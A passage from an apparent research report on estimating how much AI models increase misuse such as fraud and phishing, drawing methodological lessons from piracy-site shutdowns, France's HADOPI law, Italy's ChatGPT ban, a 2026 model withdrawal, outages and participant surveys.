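Suppose 40% of volunteers use AI on a harmless stand-in task when they are not offered training, and 70% use it when they are. The success rate is 20% in the first group and 26% in the second. The estimated effect of using AI is 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 percentage points, for people who use it only because they were offered training.

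The training must affect success only by getting more people to use AI. If the instructor explains the task, or the course makes volunteers more confident, some of the 6 points have nothing to do with AI. Researchers could offer the other group an equally long course on searching the web, although better searching might also raise that group's success rate. A harder problem is that training also makes people better at using AI. People who would have used it anyway then improve too, and the ratio wrongly includes their improvement in the effect for the additional users. Where this is likely, researchers should report the 6 points as the effect of offering training, without dividing by the increase in AI use.

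An encouragement trial also needs many more participants. If encouragement changes use by 30 percentage points, the trial needs about 11 times as many people as one in which everyone follows their assignment (1 ÷ 0.3² ≈ 11). Active Site needed about 320 people per arm to detect a doubling, so an encouragement version would need about 3,500. A trial of that size is practical for a short online task but not for eight weeks in a laboratory.

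### Which kinds of misuse are common enough?

Outside a trial, an instrument works only if the harm is common. Suppose a model doubles the number of frauds committed by people who start using it, and a staggered launch leads a tenth of fraudsters to start. If those fraudsters would otherwise have committed a typical number of frauds, total fraud rises by 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 1,600 recorded frauds in each group of regions, even if every fraud were independent. Real frauds come in campaigns, and one gang can commit hundreds, so the number needed could be several times higher.

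Online shopping fraud, phishing and account takeovers are probably common enough to study this way. Banks and email providers record many of them automatically, so the data depend less on victims reporting them. Fake reviews and spam would work too, and platforms can sometimes trace them to the sender's location. Ransomware attacks on large organisations are borderline, because researchers might have to combine data from many months or countries, and after many months the late regions would have the model as well.

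This method will not work for biological attacks or attacks on power grids. If neither group of regions records an attack, the estimated effect is zero whether the model is harmless or has doubled a very small risk.

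## Learn from shutdowns, bans and blocked sites

Researchers who cannot control who gets access to a technology can sometimes use a natural experiment, such as police closing a file-sharing site or a regulator ordering a chatbot off the market. According to Danaher and colleagues, the outcome under study must not have triggered the event, and the event must be sudden enough for researchers to distinguish the period before it from the period after.

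### Four numbers

Suppose police close a piracy site in country A, while nothing changes in country B.

| | Film sales before | Film sales after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (site closed) | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Country B (no closure) | 200 | 210 | +10 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is the change in A minus the change in B:

> (120 − 100) − (210 − 200) = 10

Subtracting the other country's change in sales from country A's removes both lasting differences between the countries and trends they share. An analyst who looked only at country A would credit the closure with all 20 extra sales. Comparing the two countries only after the closure would show that A sold 90 fewer films, and the analyst might conclude that closing the site had badly hurt sales.

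The method assumes that, without the closure, sales in both countries would have moved in parallel. Researchers can't test this directly, so they usually check whether sales moved together before the closure. If they did, that supports the assumption, but it doesn't rule out some other event affecting sales in country A that same month.

"In parallel" can mean growing by the same number of units or by the same percentage. Country B's sales grew by 10 units, which is 5%. If A's sales would also have grown by 5% without the closure, they would have reached 105, and the effect is 15 units instead of 10. Researchers who analyse the logarithm of sales assume equal percentage growth. That is usually more sensible when the groups differ in size, whether the outcome is film sales or fraud.

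### Megaupload closed everywhere at once

The US Department of Justice shut down the file-hosting site Megaupload on 19 January 2012. The site had carried about 4% of the world's internet traffic, and every country lost it at the same time, which left no unaffected country for comparison. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) therefore compared countries by how much they had used it. In December 2011, 1.8% of American internet users visited Megaupload or its sister streaming site, compared with 16.9% in Spain. If piracy displaces sales, the closure should have increased digital film sales more in Spain than in the United States.

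Three film studios supplied weekly digital sales and rentals for 12 countries. In simplified form, the model was:

> log of sales = country effect + week effect + β × (share who had used Megaupload) × (1 after the closure, 0 before)

The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, and the week effect for anything that moves all the countries together, such as a hit film. When the model also gave each country its own trend, β was between about 2.5 and 3.2 for sales, so each extra percentage point of Megaupload users was associated with roughly 3% higher sales after the closure. Danaher and Smith calculated that the studios' digital revenue over the next 18 weeks was 6.5% to 8.5% higher than it would have been without the closure.

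Countries with many Megaupload users had smaller Christmas sales peaks than the others, which could make their January sales look strong by comparison. Danaher and Smith dropped the whole Christmas season and still found an effect. They also repeated the analysis for the following winter, when no comparable site closed. The smaller Christmas peaks appeared again, but the rise after 19 January did not. A study of an AI event could easily include this kind of placebo test.

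The revenue figure depends heavily on extrapolation. Most of the variation in Megaupload use came from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico, yet the United States accounted for 63% of sales before the closure. Applying the lower estimate to those sales puts about 40% of the extra purchases in the United States, where fewer than one internet user in 50 had visited the site. If Americans reacted differently from people in those four countries, the total could be much too high or too low.

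Most former users probably bought nothing extra from these studios. The sites had about 24 million visitors in the 12 countries in December 2011, and the estimates imply 53,500 to 66,400 additional sales and rentals a week, or roughly one a month for every 80 to 100 visitors. Like the Polish book experiment, the study does not give a displacement rate.

Other file-hosting sites also tightened their rules after the raid, so the estimate includes the effect of those changes. Similarly, if a government forced one AI developer to withdraw a model, other developers might strengthen their safeguards, and a study of the withdrawal would measure the combined effect.

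### Where kino.to's users went

The Megaupload study had data on sales but not on what individual pirates did after the shutdown. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracks individual users after German authorities seized the streaming site kino.to on 8 June 2011. It uses a market research company's records of the web browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK throughout that year. Almost nobody in France, Italy or the UK used kino.to, so the people in those countries formed the comparison group.

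Before its shutdown, Kino.to received 79% of visits to unlicensed film-streaming sites in Germany. After the shutdown, its users' visits to piracy sites fell by only 27%. Most of their piracy would have stopped if they had not gone to other sites. The fall was largest in the first five weeks, then visits partly recovered. People who had already used other piracy sites increased their visits to those sites the most. Among Germans as a whole, visits to piracy sites fell by 4.5%.

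Aguiar and colleagues found no clear overall increase in visits to cinema websites, legal streaming services or Amazon's DVD pages. Germans had few convenient legal alternatives in 2011, since they could not yet subscribe to a service like Netflix. The same closure a few years later might have sent more of them to legal services.

News coverage of kino.to's closure seems to have attracted new pirates. Among Germans who had never used the site, those who clicked on a story about the closure then increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. The increase came mainly from readers of stories that named other sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal danger. The group had only 100 people, and because they chose what to read, some may already have been looking for somewhere to watch films. But the risk is plausible for AI too. A headline about a model too dangerous to sell could interest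 people who had never considered using one, and they would learn where to look from an article listing similar models.

By the end of the year, kino.to's largest rival, a new site, and a group of 17 smaller sites each had about a third of the market, so closing any single site would have achieved less than closing kino.to did.

### One blocked site or nineteen

British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites, either one at a time or many at once. A blocked site stays online, and people can still reach it through a copy at another address or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018) studied three rounds of these orders.

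| Date of blocks | Sites blocked | Change in legal viewing by former users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | The Pirate Bay | No increase |
| October–November 2013 | 19 | Paid streaming up 11% |
| November 2014 | 52 | Subscription services up 10%, free services with advertising up 11.5% |

Blocking The Pirate Bay reduced total piracy only slightly, because its users found copies of the site, used VPNs or moved to other piracy sites. Blocking 19 sites together reduced piracy substantially. The number of sites may not fully explain the difference, since these two rounds of blocking were about 18 months apart and legal streaming was growing. Danaher and colleagues conclude that blocking works when it covers many sites and good legal services are available.

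The blocks had the most effect on people who weren't strongly attached to either piracy or legal services. If AI users behave similarly, withdrawing a model will do least to stop the most committed wrongdoers, who may cause much of the harm.

For the first two rounds, the researchers sorted people into ten groups by how often they had visited the blocked sites in two earlier months. This kind of sorting can group people who were heavy users only briefly with those who always were. Someone who was ill in February might have watched 40 pirated films that month and would have watched fewer in June even if no court had intervened. Sorting people by one period and measuring their "before" behaviour in another reduces this problem.

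The British results also show that closing a single source measures only what that source adds while all the others remain available. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters can choose among three similar AI models. Withdrawing all three at once might stop 400 people, but withdrawing any one stops only 30, because its other users switch. Three separate studies would each find a 3% fall, and adding those results together would attribute 9% of the fraud to the three models when the combined effect might be 40%. A study of one withdrawal can therefore inform a decision about that model, but it cannot show how much AI contributes to fraud overall. The choice of baseline raises the same issue.

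### Laws without a clear starting date

France's HADOPI law is harder to date than a police raid because it was introduced in stages. The National Assembly debated the bill in March 2009, Parliament passed it in May, and a revised version took effect in October. The law provided for two warnings to people caught sharing files illegally and possible court action after a third offence. The first warnings went out in September 2010.

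*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared the four largest record companies' iTunes sales in France, which had passed the HADOPI law, with those in the UK, Italy, Spain, Germany and Belgium. From 30 March 2009 to May 2011, French sales were 22% to 25% higher than the comparison predicted. The researchers started the period in March 2009 because French Google searches for "HADOPI" first peaked that month, and they reasoned that people who heard about the law might change their behaviour without knowing whether it was yet in force.

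Searches are a sensible guide to public awareness, and using them to choose the date is better than picking the date when sales began to rise. But a researcher with four possible dates could try them all and report the most impressive result. It is safer to register the date, or the rule for choosing it, before looking at the outcome.

Because the law affected only France, anything else that happened there at the time could look like an effect of the law. Danaher and colleagues tested how unusual the French result was by pretending that each of the other five countries had passed the law instead. They reported a probability of about 3% that chance alone would explain the result for songs. That figure relies on an assumed distribution, because ranking six countries cannot give a probability below one in six.

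Differences between genres provide some further support. The estimated effect was 30% for rap and hip-hop (the most heavily pirated genres), 17% for rock and pop, and 7% for a group including classical and jazz. A general promotion of iTunes in France would probably have affected all genres about equally. However, the estimates are too imprecise to show that the genres really differed. The recording industry's trade body had also paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version.

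Sweden's IPRED law, which made file-sharers more likely to be caught, took effect on 1 April 2009. According to CircleID's *Sweden’s Internet Traffic Drops by a Third*, peak traffic through the country's exchange points fell that day from its usual 160 gigabits per second to about 110. But traffic had been higher than usual in the preceding days, perhaps because people were hoarding films and music. A researcher who compared the day before the law took effect with the day after would therefore have overestimated how much the law reduced traffic.

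In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and estimated that the law reduced Swedish internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36% over the first six months. The effects then almost disappeared, probably because enforcement was weak. If sales were 36% higher for six months and no higher for the next six, a yearly average would show an 18% increase but not that the effect had faded. Monthly estimates would show both the initial increase and the decline.

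Hoarding could matter even more with AI. If a developer announces a model's retirement a month ahead, a fraudster can use that month to write a year's supply of scam messages. Researchers should exclude the days between the announcement and the withdrawal from the "before" period, and should not expect harm that relies on saved material to fall right away.

### Did HADOPI work?

Several critics have offered other explanations for the French iTunes sales. TorrentFreak (2012), a file-sharing news site, pointed out that the music-streaming service Spotify was attracting attention in several of the comparison countries in early 2009. If Spotify reduced iTunes sales in the UK and Spain, French sales would look strong by comparison even if the law had no effect. Events in the comparison countries can bias the estimate as easily as events in France.

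Others suggested that new iPhones had increased iTunes sales in France. Danaher, Smith and Telang replied that this would matter only if interest in iPhones had grown more in France than elsewhere. In their published study, they report that ownership of Apple devices grew about as much in France as in the comparison group. Ownership grew most in Spain, where iTunes sales did not rise noticeably relative to the other countries.

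*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) questions whether the law deterred anyone. In a May 2012 survey of 2,000 French internet users, people who thought they were more likely to be caught were no less likely to share files. This result corrects for the effect of people's own file-sharing on their beliefs, using as an instrument the mistaken belief that the authorities also monitored offline copying, such as swapping hard drives. Arnold and colleagues credit the rise in iTunes sales to public education and better information about legal services.

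The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because French sales pulled ahead in spring 2009 and the HADOPI agency didn't start its campaigns until mid-2010, though news coverage might have informed people earlier. A survey from 2012 is also poor evidence of what people feared in 2009, when they had not yet seen how few penalties would follow. Sales in France probably did rise relative to the other countries, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the increase came from fear of punishment.

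In *The Unintended Consequences of Anti-Piracy Laws on Markets with Asymmetric Piracy*, Bellégo and De Nijs (2020) estimated that HADOPI raised American films' share of the French cinema market by 9% at the expense of other films. The increase in total cinema admissions was not statistically significant. American films were much easier to pirate while still in cinemas. Illegal links to the median American film appeared 11 days before its French release, while those to the median French film appeared 168 days after. Bellégo and De Nijs suggest that some people started paying to see American films and, with limited time and money, saw fewer French ones.

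This kind of switching can mislead anyone who uses a competing product as the comparison group. If five people see an American film instead of a French one, American admissions rise by five and French admissions fall by five. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of ten, although total admissions have not changed. A study of AI fraud could make the same mistake if fraudsters who lose access to a model go back to writing scams by hand. AI-written scams would fall while handwritten ones rose, and the difference between the two changes would exaggerate the reduction in fraud. The comparison group has to be people or places that the event does not affect, even indirectly.

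### Napster and a changing group of users

A comparison can also fail because people move between the groups. Seung-Hyun Hong's *Measuring the Effect of Napster on Recorded Music Sales* (2013) compared American households that used the internet with those that did not, before and after Napster appeared in 1999. Internet use was spreading quickly, and the new users differed from the early ones.

In an invented example, nobody changes how much they spend on music. Every three months, 100 keen fans spend $25 each, another 100 people spend $10 each, and a third 100 spend $4 each. The keen fans use the internet from the start, the second group goes online in the second year, and the third group never goes online.

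| | Average spending in year 1 | Average spending in year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users | $25.00 | $17.50 | −$7.50 |
| Non-users | $7.00 | $4.00 | −$3.00 |

A difference-in-differences estimate could show a drop in spending of $4.50 per internet user even if Napster had no effect, because the groups being compared changed. After allowing for these changes, Hong attributed about a fifth of the fall in music sales during the Napster period to file-sharing, mostly in households with children aged 6 to 17.

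Comparing AI users with non-users carries the same risk, since early adopters of chatbots differ from people who started using them years later. If a model's early users included many skilled hackers and its later users were mostly students, harm per user would fall even if no individual's behavior changed. Where possible, researchers should group people by what they did before the event and keep them in those groups.

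### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy had an early natural experiment with AI when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. It estimated that Italian output fell by about 50% over the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and data from Tor, a network that hides users' locations, showed that Italians turned to tools to bypass the ban.

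A 50% fall seems too large to reflect only the loss of ChatGPT's help. If it did, these programmers would have depended on ChatGPT for half of their combined output only four months after its release. Time spent looking for a way around the ban may explain some of the fall, and with only two days of data, much of it could be due to chance.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper on the ban by the same researchers, found more mixed effects using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban began, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban's sudden start made a comparison possible, but the estimated effect still depended on which programmers the researchers included and what they measured.

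These results are now mainly of historical interest because ChatGPT had few close competitors in March 2023, whereas someone who loses one chatbot today can choose from many others. Evasion is still a problem. Suppose a country bans a model, fraud falls by 2%, and 60% of the fraudsters who used the model keep using it through a VPN. The ban cuts off only the other 40%. If losing the model would affect all its users equally, removing it completely would reduce fraud by 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5%. But the people who evade a ban are probably more skilled or determined than those who give up, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller.

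VPNs can also distort the usage data. An Italian who connects through Switzerland is counted as a Swiss user, so recorded use falls more than actual use in Italy and rises in Switzerland. To avoid this error, a researcher needs data from people's own devices, like the browsing records in the kino.to study, or a survey that asks about VPNs.

### Nineteen days without two Anthropic models

A more recent event involved much more capable models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. Researchers could combine methods from several of the piracy studies to test whether the withdrawal reduced misuse.

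#### The groups

The withdrawal resembles Megaupload's closure more than Italy's ban, because it left no obvious group of customers with access to compare with those who lost it. If Anthropic supplied the figures, the researcher could compare regions by the share of people who had used the two models in May. Harm should fall more in regions with many users. But those regions probably also have more technology companies, richer victims and better defences, so the researcher would need to check that harm had followed similar trends in high-use and low-use regions for at least several months beforehand. Running the same analysis for June 2025 would help to rule out seasonal differences.

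If officials ordered the withdrawal because misuse was rising sharply, some of any later fall might have happened anyway as an unusual peak ended.

#### The outcomes

A 19-day window suits harms that soon follow the use of a model, such as phishing messages, fake shops and attempted account takeovers. It suits slower frauds less well, because a scam that took someone's money on 20 June might have begun in April. For the same reason, the researcher should date each harm from the start of the attack rather than the victim's report.

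Security teams also lost access to the models. If they caught fewer phishing messages as a result, recorded phishing would fall even if criminals sent just as many. Counting the messages that reach decoy mailboxes would reduce this problem, because that count does not depend on detection software.

#### The substitutes

Criminals could still turn to older models, competitors' products or open-weight models. The study would therefore measure what Anthropic's two best models added to everything else available in June 2026. A panel of volunteers who let researchers record their browsing, as in the kino.to study, could show where ordinary users went and how quickly. The panel would probably include few criminals, but without such data a result near zero would be hard to interpret, because the two models might have added little to what criminals could do, or criminals might never have used them.

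Lawfare also reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model. If that restriction overlapped with the withdrawal, people had fewer good alternatives than usual, so the estimate would be larger than for a withdrawal at another time.

#### The short window

Kino.to's former users were still changing their habits five weeks after the closure, so 19 days would capture only the initial disruption. Some fraudsters might have paused to wait for the models to return, which they would not do after a permanent withdrawal.

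The models' return gives the researcher a second event to study. If the withdrawal reduced fraud in high-use regions, fraud there should rise again in July. A coincidental trend would be unlikely to reverse just then. However, the rise could be smaller than the fall if some people kept using the alternatives they had found. Similarly, piracy of NBC's programmes did not fall all the way back to its earlier level when the programmes returned to iTunes.

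A short window also makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose criminals used the two models in 5% of frauds, and a fifth of those frauds would have failed with the next-best tool. The withdrawal would then reduce fraud by 1% overall, perhaps by 1.5% in high-use regions and 0.5% in low-use ones, a difference of one percentage point. With 19 days of data before the withdrawal and 19 days during it, a researcher would need about 310,000 recorded frauds in each group of regions in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, if frauds were independent. A longer "before" period could reduce this number by up to half. But frauds come in campaigns, so the true requirement would be much higher.

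A finding of no significant effect would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, that the models were harmless. The researcher should also report the largest reduction in harm consistent with the data, so that readers can see how imprecise the result is.

### Outages

Chatbot outages are shorter, but there are many of them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. A researcher could study phishing the same way, by comparing phishing during each outage with phishing in the same hours on other days. Averaging over dozens of outages would cancel out much of the chance variation in a single outage.

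Outages would mainly delay misuse. Someone who cannot write a phishing message at noon can write it at six, so researchers should also count messages sent over the following day or two. If 300 fewer messages than usual go out during an outage and 280 more than usual go out afterwards, the outage prevented only 20. Heavy demand can cause outages, so they may be more common at busy times, when other online activity is also unusual.

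### The closure of MrDeepfakes

The closure of MrDeepfakes in May 2025 is closer to the piracy cases. The site distributed fake sexual videos of real people, made without their consent, and hosted forums where people exchanged techniques and commissioned new videos. It shut down after a service provider stopped working with it, so the timing is more useful to researchers than if the owners had closed a site that was already losing users.

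A researcher could compare people who had appeared mainly in videos on MrDeepfakes with people who had appeared mainly in videos on other sites, and count new videos of each group across the web. Counting only the videos that disappeared with the site would repeat the mistake of treating every lost visit to kino.to as piracy prevented. The closure might also harm the comparison group, if creators moved to other sites and started making videos of the people already popular there. The closure would then look more effective than it was.

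The timing also makes the closure's effect hard to measure. On 19 May 2025, about two weeks after the site closed, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish such images. Researchers studying the following months would have to separate the effect of the closure from that of the law, perhaps by also looking at creators outside the United States. The two weeks before the signing would be too short to study the closure alone, given how long kino.to's users took to settle elsewhere. Researchers who find out where the creators went should leave the names of those sites out of the published paper, since news stories that named alternatives to kino.to seem to have sent them new visitors.

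## Ask people what they would have done

Researchers can start a survey at any time, without waiting for a shutdown to study. For most kinds of AI misuse, no suitable shutdown will ever happen. But a survey only helps if people know what they would otherwise have done and are willing to admit it.

Piracy researchers have tried three approaches. The most common is to ask people how much they copied and how much they bought, then test whether those who copied more bought less. The second is to ask people directly what they would have done if the copy had not been available. The third is to offer hypothetical choices with prices and infer the answer from what people pick, as Leung did in 2013 for Microsoft Office in Hong Kong.

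In a hypothetical choice-based survey, 100 students choose between a $100 licensed program, a $5 pirated copy, a free alternative and nothing. Sixty pick the pirated copy. When the researcher removes that option, 12 of the 60 switch to the licensed program, so the displacement rate is 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2. If the licence cost $50, perhaps 24 would switch and the rate would be 0.4. The survey states the price, whereas someone who answers "I would have bought it" may have any price in mind. But nobody in the survey spends real money, so students may choose the licensed program more readily than they would in a shop.

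An uplift researcher could offer people a similar set of choices: a new model, an open-weight model that takes a day to set up, a web forum, or an acquaintance who might talk to the police. The options would differ in how much time and money they take and in the risk of getting caught.

### What students said about their albums

Rob and Waldfogel surveyed 412 students at four American colleges for *Piracy on the High C's* (2004), the working paper behind their 2006 article. Each student saw a list of 261 hit albums from 1999 onwards and reported which ones they had, how they had got them and what each was worth to them. Students also listed every album they had obtained in the past year.

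The estimated displacement rate depends heavily on the albums studied and the statistical method. The ranges below follow from the published standard errors. A negative rate means downloading adds sales.

| Albums | Method | Displacement rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits since 1999 | Simple regression | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.13 |
| Hits since 1999 | Same student, different release years | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
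| Obtained in the past year | Simple regression | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.34 |
| Obtained in the past year | College as instrument | 0.88 | −0.02 to 1.78 |
| Obtained in the past year | Broadband access as instrument | 1.47 | −0.20 to 3.13 |

The rate for all hits is low partly because only about a fifth of the students had broadband in 1999. Many bought that year's albums before they could easily download them, so downloading could not have replaced those purchases.

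The familiar figure of one lost sale for every five downloads comes from the simple regression. The comparison of students with fast and slow connections gave rates four to eight times as high, but those estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero. Rob and Waldfogel treat the one-in-five figure as conservative because keen music fans both download and buy more.

The answers to their questions about value depended heavily on the wording. They asked most students to imagine that they no longer had an album and to say the most they would pay to get it back. They asked the others how much money they would want in exchange for never hearing it again. The average value of a purchased hit was $12.70 with the first wording and $56,344 with the second. A few enormous answers inflated the second average, but the medians still differed, at $12 and $100. An uplift study that asks what a model is worth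 to people could have the same problem.

Of the hits they had bought, students valued 58% at less than $15, even though a CD cost roughly that much. One reason is that they had grown tired of some of them. Rob and Waldfogel therefore ran a second survey, in which 92 students recalled the most they would have paid for each album when they first got it. These students had downloaded 592 albums and valued 154 of them at $15 or more. If they would have bought exactly those 154 had they been unable to download, the displacement rate is 154 ÷ 592 = 0.26, close to the simple regression's 0.19.

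The agreement is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. The instructions told students to give a value at or above the going price if they would have bought the album, so the valuation question was largely the direct question in another form. Students also valued the albums one at a time, and a student who values 20 albums at $15 each may not have $300 to spend.

Even "downloaded an album" turned out to be vague. On average, the 25 students in a follow-up survey had at least one shared song from 19.7 of the hit albums, but had downloaded only 4.0 in full. Rob and Waldfogel inferred that students counted an album as downloaded once they had three or four of its songs. "Used AI" is at least as vague, since it could mean one question or a month of daily help.

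### The European Commission's survey

Researchers usually avoid asking people directly what they would have done. Van der Ende, Poort and colleagues (2015) explain in *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* that people find it hard to imagine a world without illegal sites and tend to give socially acceptable answers. But Hardy and colleagues note that a 2017 industry estimate of $315 million in lost American book sales relied on asking e-book readers what they would do if the pirated version were not available.

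The European Commission paid the consultancy Ecorys for van der Ende's study, which covered music, films and series, books and games in Germany, the UK, Spain, France, Poland and Sweden. CopyBuzz, a copyright campaign site, reports in *EC Diagnosed with © ‘Ostrich Syndrome’* that Ecorys surveyed almost 30,000 people in September and October 2014. About half of adults and 72% of minors had illegally downloaded or streamed something that year.

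Van der Ende and colleagues found no robust evidence that piracy displaced sales in any of the four categories. They added that piracy may still have had an effect that their analysis could not reliably detect.

Recent hit films were the exception. The researchers gave people a list of 100 films and asked how they had watched each one, including repeat viewings. Comparing the same person's behaviour across many films largely avoids the problem that film lovers watch more films both legally and illegally. For every ten hit films that people watched illegally, they watched four fewer legally. For second viewings, the loss was two in ten. The researchers estimated that these films lost 5% of sales in total. With a displacement rate of 0.4, that implies about one illegal viewing for every eight legal ones.

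Another part of the survey asked people what they would have paid for the last thing they pirated. For films and series, only about a fifth would have paid the current price, which is half the displacement rate for hit films. Both results can be right, because people want hit films more than the average film or episode, and someone who would not pay full price might still have watched through a subscription. But taken alone, each would give a reader quite a different idea of how much piracy costs the industry.

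Ecorys delivered the report in May 2015, but the public did not see it for more than two years. Green members of the European Parliament obtained it through a freedom-of-information request, according to infojustice, and the news site Netzpolitik posted it online. A library record dates the Commission's own publication of the report, by van der Ende and colleagues, to September 2017. The Next Web's *EU paid for a report that concluded piracy isn't harmful* (2017) accused the Commission of trying to hide the findings. The delay does not prove that motive, and the headline misstated the report's finding, which the report had warned against treating as evidence of no harm.

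A developer that runs its own uplift surveys could face the same suspicion. It can avoid this by committing to a publication date before anyone sees the results.

### When pirates buy more

A more recent survey shows how misleading simple comparisons can be. *Digital piracy in times of Covid-19* (Mazzei, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers collected from 25,939 people in 14 countries in January 2022. To encourage honest answers, the questionnaire never used words such as "illegal" or "piracy". It named popular sites and tools in each country and asked how much people got from them.

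In simple regressions, people who pirated more also consumed more legally, for all four types of content. For films and series, each extra pirated item was associated with about one extra legal one. Adjusting for how interested people said they were in films, music, books or games hardly changed these results, but a single question about interest does not capture how keen someone is.

Mazzei and colleagues therefore used people's attitudes to minor offences, such as jaywalking or travelling without a ticket, as an instrument. People who are relaxed about these offences are more likely to pirate, and the researchers assume that this attitude affects how much they buy only through piracy. Using the instrument changed the results considerably.

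| Content | Displacement rate with the instrument | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.73 | 0.40 to 1.05 |
| Films and series | −0.53 | −0.81 to −0.24 |
| Books | 0.19 | −0.67 to 1.05 |
| Games | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.43 |

The range for books includes both a lost sale for every pirated copy and two extra sales for every three copies.

Some of the results by age are hard to believe. Among minors, each pirated book was associated with 4.1 fewer legal ones. Mazzei and colleagues suggest that children have a fixed amount of required reading, but this could explain a drop of at most one book, since a child who pirates a required book has only one fewer to buy. The estimate is very imprecise, and the instrument may also be flawed, because people who travel without a ticket may be short of money and buy less for that reason. Mazzei and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such hidden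 differences.

This instrument would be even worse for AI misuse. People who are relaxed about breaking rules are probably more willing to commit fraud with or without a model, so the estimate of the model's harm would include harm that their attitudes caused.

The researchers also dropped roughly the top tenth of reported consumption, because very high figures are often mistakes. That is sensible for music, but in a misuse survey the heaviest users might cause most of the harm, so it would be better to check their answers than to discard them.

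Hardy and colleagues' randomised experiment with Polish books avoids these problems because nobody had to remember or admit anything. It also gives a reason to distrust confident opinions. The publishers who stayed in the study all believed that piracy hurt their sales, but none offered evidence, and the experiment was too small to show whether they were right.

Researchers could test survey answers with an experiment. They could ask readers what they would do if pirated copies were unavailable, then remove the pirated copies of a randomly chosen half of the titles. Comparing sales of the two halves would show how far such answers can be trusted.

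### What Active Site's participants believed

Active Site's laboratory trial came close to such a test for AI. Hong and colleagues asked participants in both arms about AI's usefulness in weeks 2 and 8. By week 8, people in the internet arm had become more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI arm had become less convinced that it had helped.

The trial assigned people to the two arms at random, so both groups probably began with similar views. Both arms found the work about equally hard and frustrating, so Hong and colleagues think the AI arm lost confidence because of specific weaknesses in the models. This fits the cloning task, where the models often gave wrong answers. The internet arm never saw those mistakes, so when its members got stuck, they could imagine that a chatbot would have solved the problem. OpenAI also launched GPT-5 during the trial, and the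 publicity may have raised their expectations.

Neither group was well placed to judge AI's real effect. The AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average than the internet arm, but its members couldn't know how long they would have taken without AI. Members of the internet arm had no way to tell that AI made no detectable difference to cloning. A researcher who interviewed only the internet arm in week 8 would have reported more uplift than one who interviewed only the AI arm.

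Anthropic collected answers like these for Claude Mythos 5.2. Of 16 participants, 13 said they needed the model to finish in time. If they were right and all 16 finished, 3 ÷ 16, or about 19%, would have succeeded without it. But people who have just used a model can only imagine how they would have done without it, and Active Site's participants lost some of their enthusiasm over several weeks. A survey after a short exercise may be too early to capture that change.

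A developer can measure the error by adding a control arm. Suppose participants in the AI arm estimate, on average, that they would have had a 30% chance of succeeding without AI, and 65% of them succeed. Their answers imply an uplift of 35 percentage points. If 50% of the control arm succeed, the real uplift is 15 points, and people underestimated their unaided chances by 20 points. The developer could use this 20-point error to adjust answers from a later exercise without a control arm, if the task and participants were similar.

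### Logs and interviews

Unlike people's answers about what they would have done, logs do not depend on memory. Active Site recorded participants' searches, prompts and time on websites. Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and made fewer internet searches than those in the other arm, so AI replaced some searching. The logs cannot show whether the skipped searches would have worked.

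Faster activity also does not always mean faster progress. On the cloning task, participants in the AI arm asked for materials sooner than those in the internet arm, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. A developer that saw only the first requests would have overestimated how much its model helped.

Logs have gaps too. The researchers could not export files from Claude, so their count of uploaded images covers only the OpenAI and Google models. Some of the 40% of participants who appear never to have uploaded an image may have uploaded one to Claude.

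Interviews can fill some gaps if people answer. In Active Site's internet arm, four people admitted using AI and seven gave no answer, so even if nobody lied, the share who used it could be from 5% to 14%.

Researchers can make it safer to confess by using randomised response. Each participant secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the researcher can still estimate the total:

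> share who used AI = 2 × (share who say yes − 0.5)

If 60% say yes, about 20% used AI. But the coin adds a lot of noise. With 76 people, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 1,500 people. For a small trial, device records and an amnesty are more useful.

Real wrongdoers have stronger reasons to lie, and they may overstate or understate how much the model helped. A fraudster awaiting sentence may exaggerate the model's role to look less responsible, or credit it with work that an accomplice did. A hacker who wants to impress others may deny needing any help. Investigators also interview only those they catch, who may be less skilled than the rest and more dependent on AI.

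An interviewer gets better evidence by asking "How did you write these messages before you had the model?" than "Could you have done this without it?", because police can check the answer to the first question against old messages, payments and accounts. Past behaviour is still only a guide, since an offender who worked alone last year may have better tools available now.

### Developers' threat reports

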